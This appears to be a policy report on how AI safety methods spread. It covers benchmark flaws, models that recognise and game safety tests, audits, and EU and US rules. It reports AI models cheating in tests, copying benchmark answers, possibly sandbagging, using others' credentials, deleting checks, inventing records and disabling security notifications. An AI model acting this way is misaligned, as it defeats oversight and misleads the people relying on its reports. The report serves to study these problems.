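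Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), gives a rate of about 30% for the same model in a different set of tests. Both figures can be right because the tests used different situations, and some situations invite cheating more than others. A developer can compare two models' scores within either test, but not across the two.

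### How a widely used test failed

SWE-bench Pro, a public coding test, gives a model a request for a change to a real software project and then runs hidden tests on the code the model writes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it to other developers because an earlier test had become contaminated. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

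OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks had three steps:

1. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times by running the tests and studying the code. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set, to be broken.
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249, or 34.1%, to be broken.

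Some hidden tests required details that weren't in the instructions, such as a particular way of writing the code, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little and let incomplete work pass. Some instructions were vague, and a few misled the model. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that checked too little. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

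The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 70% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests checked for, passed tests that checked too little, or seen the solutions before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

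Repeating the test did not reveal these faults. When the Center for AI Safety set up SWE-bench Pro itself, it reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Two teams that run the same faulty questions will tend to get the same faulty result, so somebody also has to read the questions.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post apparently written the day after OpenAI recommended the test, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Its writer had already reported the problem to the maintainers and received no reply. OpenAI's audit cost much more because five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks. Few academic teams could pay for that. The audit may still have missed faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

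SWE-bench Pro measures ability, not safety, but OpenAI says it considers such results when deciding whether to release models. A public funder that wants developers to rely on a test should therefore budget for an audit before recommending it and for someone to answer complaints afterwards.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a sound test can mislead if the model recognises it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of the prompts it takes for real and to 1% of those it recognises as a test. If it recognises a quarter of the test prompts, the tester measures a rate of 4%. If a method raises that share to three-quarters and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2%, as in the university's example, but real users get as many harmful answers as before. Using 2,000 prompts instead of 500 would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

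OpenAI said that the training behind its own result on covert actions might have made the models better at spotting tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company found that each generation of models is better at recognising tests. Stronger models detect invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. A new model may easily detect a test that an earlier one did not, even when OpenAI builds the simulation from real conversations.

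A safety test can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the test. According to Infobae, the test measured whether coding agents respect warnings, the real-use data came from anonymised records of OpenAI's Codex, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

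A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. The real situations matched the test only roughly, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

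Another developer's model may react differently. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post covers a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If they are right, a finding about how one model responds to tests did not hold for the next version.

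Chinese companies' models also have this problem. The research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

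Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but the model may not write down everything that affects its answer. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also warns that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make both the model and any safeguard look better than they are.

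OpenAI has tried an approach that doesn't rely on what the model writes. It trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model's code prefers one style and EU law requires another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. OpenAI then measured how often each copy used the first style, *f*:

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the law prefers *f*

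If the first copy used the style in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. When OpenAI applied the method to successive stages of one o3 training run, the gap shifted increasingly in the grader's favour. A developer could use this method to check whether a model is likely to show testers what they want to see. But the method requires training two copies of the model, so no outsider could use it without help.

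Comparing a test with real use also depends on the developer, because only the developer has the usage records. A university can publish a method with a convincing test score but can't know whether the score reflects ordinary use. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for secure access for independent testers. The access may matter as much as the new evaluations.

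### How rival drug companies qualified kidney tests

The drug industry shows how competitors can come to rely on one another's safety tests. A new drug can damage the kidneys, so companies look for this in animals before giving the drug to people. The older tests measure creatinine and urea nitrogen in the blood, but these levels often don't change until the kidneys have lost much of their function. By the early 2000s several companies had found better biomarkers, measurable signs such as a protein in the urine. But no company could be sure that regulators would accept another firm's marker, or even its own.

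In 2006 the Critical Path Institute, an American nonprofit that works with regulators, set up the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. Its members were rival drug companies that agreed to share safety tests they had developed privately and to test one another's methods. Officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency advised them. The work on kidney markers went roughly as follows:

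1. Companies, chiefly Merck and Novartis, contributed markers and data.
2. Scientists gave rats various doses of substances known to damage the kidneys, and gave other rats substances that damage different organs.
3. Pathologists examined the kidneys under a microscope. Their findings served as the correct answer.
4. The consortium compared how well the new markers and the old blood tests matched those findings.
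5. It submitted the data to both regulators in 2007, with a statement of the purpose and conditions for which it thought the evidence was good enough. Regulators call this the context of use.

In 2008 both agencies accepted seven urinary markers, including albumin, cystatin C and KIM-1. The accepted context of use was detecting sudden kidney damage from drugs in rat studies, where companies could use the markers in addition to the old blood tests. For human trials, regulators would consider the markers case by case until they had more evidence. Within those limits, any company could rely on the markers without proving their value again, whether or not it belonged to the consortium.

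The decision came a little over two years after the consortium was founded. After that, the FDA did not qualify a panel of kidney markers for human trials until 2018, when it accepted six of them for early studies in healthy volunteers. By the end of that year it had completed only about eight biomarker qualifications in total. Companies could trust the decisions this procedure produced, but it produced few of them in ten years.

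### What AI can borrow from the drug industry

The most useful thing to copy is the context of use, which states the conditions under which a result applies. "Our classifier blocks harmful answers" is too broad to verify. A funder could instead state that the classifier works for English text conversations, on three named models, as a second check behind the developer's own filter. The statement would add that it cut harmful answers by at least one percentage point on 2,000 new prompts. A developer could then see that nobody has tested it on images or in Hindi.

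Having rivals test one another's methods would also carry over to AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged tests in 2025, so they could presumably exchange a safeguard. If Anthropic tried a publicly funded method on Claude and OpenAI tried it on GPT, neither could dismiss the other's results as the inventor's optimism. As in rat studies, it makes sense to keep the old test alongside the new one, because a failure of the new method then does less damage.

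The comparison fails mainly because AI models change so quickly. Rat kidneys worked the same way in 2018 as in 2008, but developers replace their models within months. xAI published model cards for four versions of Grok in the year to August 2026. If AI safety methods took as long to qualify as the kidney markers did, few customers would still be using the models the decision applied to.

A funder could partly solve this by approving a test procedure rather than a result. Experts would decide once where the prompts come from, how responses are marked, how many prompts are needed and how large a reduction is required. The developer or an institute would then repeat the test on every new model, perhaps in a few days, and the approval would lapse for any model that hadn't passed. The tester would need new prompts each time, most obviously from a held-out test set. It would also have to check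 whether the new model recognises the test, which could take longer than the test itself.

AI safety also lacks a check like the one pathologists had when they looked at a kidney under a microscope to see whether the marker had been right. Testers can often agree on whether an answer contains bomb-making instructions, but they have no comparable way to establish that a model isn't hiding something. Qualification is therefore more realistic for a filter against dangerous chemistry than for a method said to make models honest.

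Regulators also gave drug companies a reason to use an accepted marker. A company has to show regulators evidence of safety, and with an accepted marker it didn't have to argue that the marker was reliable. AISI or CAISI could publish a list of methods it considered reliable, but where no law requires developers to provide such evidence, the list would only save them the work of checking the methods themselves.

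### What the adopter actually installed

A verified method can still fail because of how a developer sets it up. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests when it reads every message. To save computing power, a developer runs it on a random fifth of its messages, so it catches only 19% of all dangerous requests. The developer can truthfully say that it uses the method, and the published test result is still correct. Mistakes can have the same effect, as when xAI discovered that a faulty setting had limited a multilingual test to English.

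An outside auditor can catch some of this by sending test requests to the finished product, if the developer's terms allow it. If the product stops far fewer than 95% of them, something is wrong. To find the cause, the auditor needs the developer's settings: which version of the classifier it runs, on what share of messages, in which languages, how certain the classifier must be to flag a message, and what happens after a flag. The developer also has to show that the settings stay the same after the auditor leaves.

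Developers do some of this verification themselves. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in its models. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that stood in their way and inventing records without telling the user. In a separate internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on the chat service Slack. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. Inspecting a safeguard when it is installed therefore can't rule out that the model it protects against will later disable it. OpenAI decides which of its findings to publish, so a rival can't treat them as an independent check.

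Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work temporarily inside the company they assess. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described one such arrangement on 13 November 2026 in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff are to work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

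| Subject | What Transluce gets | What OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning, plus selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | The decision on any request for more |
| Money | Computing power, devices and workspace, but no payment | – |
| Staff | Its own people on site | The right to approve them |
| Report | Editorial control, and the right to say that restrictions affected its conclusions | The right to ask for redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |
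| Disputes | A route to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | – |

The committee will receive the unredacted report. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not like an employee's.

These terms are better than those of an ordinary outside test because the evaluators can read the model's reasoning and study old transcripts. Transluce removes one source of pressure by refusing payment, but it hopes to expand the arrangement in 2027, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, since those models may be the most capable.

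The pilot assesses how good OpenAI's own tests are. A similar team could check whether OpenAI has correctly installed a method from elsewhere, which the pilot doesn't cover. With access to the code and live settings, the team might need only days to compare an installed classifier with the published version. A government institute could do the same work, and it wouldn't depend on a developer for its next project.

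Reports of such checks are useful to rivals only if they contain enough detail. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, lists what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how they built the test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and how they interpreted the score.

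A report on a shared safeguard would also need to give the exact model version, the number of independent prompts, the grader's error rate and any signs that the model recognised the test. Most of this fits on one page. Developers who ran the test properly already have the figures, so reporting them takes little work and makes a weak test much easier to spot.

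## Rules, audits and purchasing that make adoption pay

Until recently, AI developers had no legal duty like the one that makes drug companies show that their products are safe. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't evaluate their most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models.

### How a requirement changes the decision

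Without a rule, a developer can count on gaining from adoption only if its benefit minus its spending, *b − c*, is larger than *d*, the business at stake with its rival. A penalty makes holding out more expensive. If *f* is the fine and *q* is the chance that the authorities discover the failure and impose the fine, adoption pays when:

*b − c + q · f > d*

In one of the earlier invented cases, *b* was $20 million, *c* was $5 million and *d* was $30 million. Holding out was worth $15 million more than adopting, so the expected fine must exceed $15 million to make adopting the better choice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will fine companies at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A single fine of that size would not change the decision even if discovery were certain. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum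 fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, so a chance of just over 2.5% of paying the full fine would be enough.

A rule that binds both developers also removes the advantage of not adopting, and each then gains $15 million instead of nothing. A developer may therefore welcome a rule that it would not follow alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* attributes this effect to the EU AI Act, because it raises the minimum standard for every covered company at once.

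The law has this effect only on the companies it covers. Illinois's heaviest duties apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A rival below either threshold can still win customers by doing less.

### Naming a method, a result or the state of the art

A government that wants to stop models from helping people make nerve agents could order every developer to install a particular publicly funded classifier. It could also require a result, for example that independent testers obtain dangerous help from no more than one prompt in 1,000. Or it could require state-of-the-art safeguards and let developers and officials work out what that means.

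If officials order developers to install a specific classifier, the publicly funded research behind it gains users immediately. But if someone builds a better classifier a year later, developers must keep running the old one until officials change the rule. Few companies will invest in an improvement that developers aren't allowed to use in place of the required classifier. This is a serious risk when developers replace their models within months.

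If a rule requires a particular result, developers can use whatever achieves it, including their own filters, so the public classifier has to compete on price and performance. Every developer still has to take the official test, because officials need a way to tell whether it has achieved the result. Under such a rule, developers are therefore more likely to adopt publicly funded tests than publicly funded safeguards.

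A rule that requires developers to follow the state of the art can cover new methods without being amended, but people disagree about what qualifies. A developer may argue that a six-month-old technique is unproven, and a cautious regulator may accept whatever most companies already do. New public research is more likely to qualify if a regulator or standards body recognises it in writing.

### How wind-shear detection reached airliners

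Aviation regulators have tried more than one of these approaches on wind shear, a change in wind speed or direction over a short distance. The most dangerous kind usually comes from a microburst, a column of cold air that falls from a storm and spreads out when it reaches the ground. An aircraft flying through one meets a headwind, then a downdraft, then a tailwind, and can lose speed and height faster than its engines can restore them. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wind shear caused or contributed to 80 accidents at US airports with control towers from 1964 to 1985, and 576 people died in them.

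On 2 August 1985, Delta Air Lines Flight 191 hit a microburst on its approach to Dallas-Fort Worth. The Flight Safety Foundation puts the number of deaths at 137. The government's response combined research and regulation:

- In July 1986 NASA and the FAA agreed to study whether an aircraft could detect wind shear ahead of it.
- In September 1988 the FAA ordered airlines to install warning and flight guidance equipment and train their crews, in FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements* (1988).
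- In April 1990 it changed the rule to accept systems that look ahead.
- In 1991 and 1992 NASA flew a Boeing 737 into microbursts to test such systems.
- In September 1994 the FAA certified the first forward-looking radar for this purpose.

The programme needed a common measure of danger. NASA researchers developed the F-factor, which Proctor, Hinton and Bowles (2000), in *A Windshear Hazard Index*, define as:

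F = (rate of change of tailwind) / *g* − *w* / *V*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *w* is the speed of the rising air (negative in a downdraft) and *V* is the aircraft's airspeed. If an aircraft is flying at 75 metres per second, its tailwind is growing by 1 metre per second every second and the air is sinking at 6 metres per second, F is 0.10 + 0.08, or 0.18. A typical twin-engine jet has spare thrust equal to about 0.17 of its weight, so in these conditions it would lose speed or height whatever the pilot did.

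Onboard radars must use the F-factor to get FAA certification, so rival manufacturers have to measure the danger of wind shear in the same way. The FAA averages the F-factor over one kilometre because very short gusts are only turbulence. It considers wind shear hazardous above 0.1, and a system must give an alert at 0.13. The flight recorder from Delta 191 showed more than 0.25 just before the crash.

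The research also showed which sensors worked. Arbuckle, Lewis and Hinton (1996), in *Airborne Systems Technology Application to the Windshear Threat*, describe flights through more than 75 microbursts and strong gust fronts, during which instruments on the aircraft measured the true F-factor. Radar predictions for 47 microbursts had a 92% correlation with the measured values and gave up to 60 seconds' warning. A laser system worked well in dry Denver but gave no alerts in humid Orlando. An infrared device detected several microbursts, but NASA found no direct relation between the temperature changes the device sensed and the danger.

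NASA and the FAA shared the programme's progress with manufacturers at five conferences between 1987 and 1993. NASA's researchers also helped write the certification guidelines, and felt that this made their own work more useful. A NASA history of the test aircraft (2023) remarks that "technology neither drives nor sells itself" and reaches a similar conclusion about cooperative research.

### What the rule did and what the research did

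The programme contributed little to the first rule. The rule required reactive systems, which detect wind shear only once the aircraft is in it, while a better method was still in development. The FAA had certified a reactive system in November 1985, before the joint research began.

FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements* (1990) records Delta's warning that requiring reactive systems might hold back predictive ones. Turbulence Prediction Systems, which made the infrared device, objected that the installation timetable would commit airlines to reactive equipment before predictive systems were ready. The FAA agreed to accept predictive systems once it had certified them, and it let airlines with an approved plan finish installation as late as 1993. But it refused to automatically extend the deadline for airlines that tested predictive systems. Later results from the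 infrared device showed that the FAA was right to require certification.

The rule allowed both methods, and manufacturers competed to supply the better one. AlliedSignal Bendix and Rockwell Collins had predictive systems in service when Westinghouse won certification for its own, according to Flight International. Rockwell Collins had modified one of its weather radars for NASA's tests. Westinghouse drew on military radar, so NASA's work was not the only source of the technology.

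Wind shear accidents became much less common. Arbuckle and colleagues counted at least 26 US airline accidents since 1964 in which wind shear was a cause. Weber (2007) reported none since 1994. Roland Bowles, who directed the programme, estimated in Electronic Design's *Making The Skies Safer* that the rate had fallen from one accident a year to one every ten years. However, the FAA had also introduced a new training programme in 1987, and airports installed better ground radar during the 1990s.

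Hallowell and Cho (2010), in *Wind-Shear System Cost-Benefit Analysis*, tried to separate these effects with a model of expected accident costs from 2010 to 2032:

| Protection in place | Expected cost, compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Pilot training | 74% |
| Training and airborne systems | 32% |
| Training, airborne systems and ground sensors | 5% |

Airborne systems seem to remove 42 percentage points of the cost, but this depends on the order of the calculation. If they were counted last, after training and ground sensors, the same figures would give a reduction of only about seven points. Some inputs are also weak. Hallowell and Cho had almost no data on how often pilots recognise the visible signs of a microburst, so they assumed 50%.

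The first rule put reactive wind-shear systems on every airliner it covered. An aircraft with one has about a 38% chance of escaping a wind-shear encounter without touching the ground. The research helped to produce predictive radar, which offers much better protection. It was often more than 95% effective, though only in simulations, and the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

Neither ensured that every airline chose the better system. Only about 63% of the airline fleet had predictive radar when Hallowell and Cho wrote, two decades after the FAA agreed to accept it. They calculated that fitting it to the whole fleet would have raised the combined benefit of training and airborne systems from 68% to 91%. A rule that accepts either method doesn't block the new one, but it may let companies keep using the old one for a long time.

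AI developers are a harder case than airlines. NASA could check a prediction by flying into a microburst, but nobody has an equally direct way to check whether a model is hiding something. Microbursts also don't become harder to detect when engineers build better radar. Airlines lost little business by installing cockpit warning systems, because passengers hardly notice them. Drivers would notice the alcohol sensor for cars, so it is closer to AI in this respect.

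### The EU's duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations

None of the main AI instruments names a publicly funded method that developers must use. Some contain wording that could lead them to one:

| Instrument | Position in late 2026 | Wording closest to a shared method |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" |
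| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Based on the same template as California's law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The same phrase as in California |
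| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Companies will "meet regularly to establish standards" |

The EU wording is the strongest because it applies to the evaluation itself. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers may use their own software if it meets the standard, so the Act does not require them to run Inspect.

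The Act calls for evaluation tools that are both standardised and state of the art. This will often be difficult, because experts can take years to agree on a standard, and by then researchers may be using newer methods. The Code of Practice avoids some of this delay by describing good evaluations in general terms, for example by saying that they should make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities. Its signatories also commit to using independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

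Developers can rely on the Code until the EU has a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is presumed to have met the duties it covers. A harmonised standard is probably the best legal route for a shared method. If it included a publicly funded test procedure, a developer that chose another method would have to prove that its own was adequate. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but it can't opt out of the Act.

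### State laws that turn promises into duties

The state laws focus on what developers write about themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating" the standards and best practices quoted in the table. NIST guidance could count as a national standard, but a company could meet the requirement with a few sentences about how it considers such guidance.

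The duty is stronger when a developer names a specific method. If the developer commits in its framework to running a particular government test before every release, it must do so, and from 2028 an outside auditor will check each year whether it has. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. To drop a shared method that it now uses by choice, the developer would then have to change its framework and publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days.

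The same arrangement also rewards vague promises. An auditor can easily find that a company missed a named test on three models, but will struggle to show that it broke a promise to "conduct appropriate evaluations". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. But the developer's aims may still be modest, because the law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework to achieve.

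The audits could also provide missing evidence on uptake. Each auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. By late 2028, outsiders may be able to see which public tests several companies run, if the redactions don't remove those details.

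New York's law, unlike Illinois's, doesn't require audits. The two laws also differ in a few details, such as how many deaths or serious injuries define a catastrophe (100 in New York, 50 in Illinois). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states otherwise use the same core template. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this template as the basis for a de facto national standard. Uniform rules are cheaper to follow and also bind OpenAI's largest rivals. But the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, so the laws could change before the first Illinois audit.

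The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. A certifier could have required a shared method and changed it without new legislation, but certifiers competing for customers might have been tempted to require less. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct, without requiring developers to hire a registered auditor. As of July 2026, California had no equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement, which Levi and colleagues described that month as unique among the three states' laws.

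Another bill from the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy part of the law by accepting the EU's safety requirements or signing an agreement with a federal agency. Such a provision could give CAISI's voluntary testing agreements legal value they now lack.

### What the White House Accord can do

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company is to set up internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Gan reports that, according to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

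The external auditors could become regular users of shared tests, and the companies could settle which tests to use at their meetings on standards. But the Accord contains no penalties and does not require anyone to publish an audit. In the adoption condition, *f* is zero except for any embarrassment a company would suffer if others learned that it had ignored its promise, and keeping results secret reduces that embarrassment.

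Gan's model also illustrates how developers might respond if audits led them to do more safety work. In its invented scenario, raising every developer's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. At the same time, developers increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power by using capacity that had served customers. With the same safety work and a joint limit on the pace of research, the chance falls to about 4%. Even a binding version of the Accord would therefore miss much of the possible benefit unless it also addressed the pace of research.

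### Purchasing, insurance and liability

A government can also make adoption a condition of its own contracts. The profit from the contract then becomes part of *b*. In the example above, a contract that earned a developer more than $15 million would make adoption worthwhile. However, the developer could install the safeguard only in the version it sells to the government. A purchasing condition therefore works best for evaluations of the underlying model, which all the developer's customers use.

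The US government has already used purchasing conditions to influence language models. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require vendors to meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These conditions don't concern weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so they give developers no particular reason to adopt a shared method for dealing with those dangers.

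Insurers could reward adoption with lower premiums. Suppose a policy covers losses of up to $500 million, the chance of a full claim is 1% a year, and a shared method halves that chance. The insurer's expected payments fall by $2.5 million a year, so it can cut the premium by at most that much. The discount would help with a cheap method but would not offset $15 million in lost business. The insurer also has no financial reason to reduce damage beyond the policy's limit, which the worst AI disasters would exceed.

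So far, insurers have often chosen not to cover AI risks. Since January 2026, standard wording in the United States has let them exclude claims involving generative AI from general business policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect how a developer manages it. Compulsory insurance would change this if enough insurers were willing to offer cover.

Liability can push developers towards a method before any regulator requires it. In American negligence law, a company must take reasonable care, and following industry custom is not a complete defence. In the best-known case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, observing that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption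 of new and available devices".

By the same reasoning, a developer would find it harder to excuse not using a safeguard that is free and well tested. Public funders could strengthen that argument by publishing clear evidence of what a method does and what it costs to run. A claimant would still have to prove that the safeguard would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when many people and programs contributed.

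Lawsuits seem to influence developers. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Public criticism may have mattered as much as the lawsuit. OpenAI developed its own controls, so the episode is evidence that liability can lead to more safety work, but not that it leads developers to adopt a shared method.

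### Compliance without safety

Critics of safety requirements argue that companies will learn to satisfy the rule without reducing the danger. In July 1994, for example, a USAir DC-9 crashed in a microburst at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 37 people. It carried a reactive wind-shear warning system of the kind the FAA had required, but the system gave no alert, and investigators blamed its software design. When Proctor and colleagues later simulated NASA's radar in the same conditions, it gave a warning more than 30 seconds before the aircraft met the wind shear.

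Requiring a result rather than a method removes one cause of this problem, since a company can't comply just by owning the right equipment. But companies can still cheat. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Independent researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and the EU later made road tests part of its approval process. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test create the same difficulty, even if no developer intends it. A results-based rule for AI therefore needs checks on real use as well as laboratory tests.

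Auditors need to be independent of the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, and many auditors falsely reported that pollution was just below the legal limit. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became far more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

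Illinois has adopted some of these protections. A developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and access to all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again the following year has a reason to be lenient. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators could extend those fees to pay for the audits and let the state assign the auditors.
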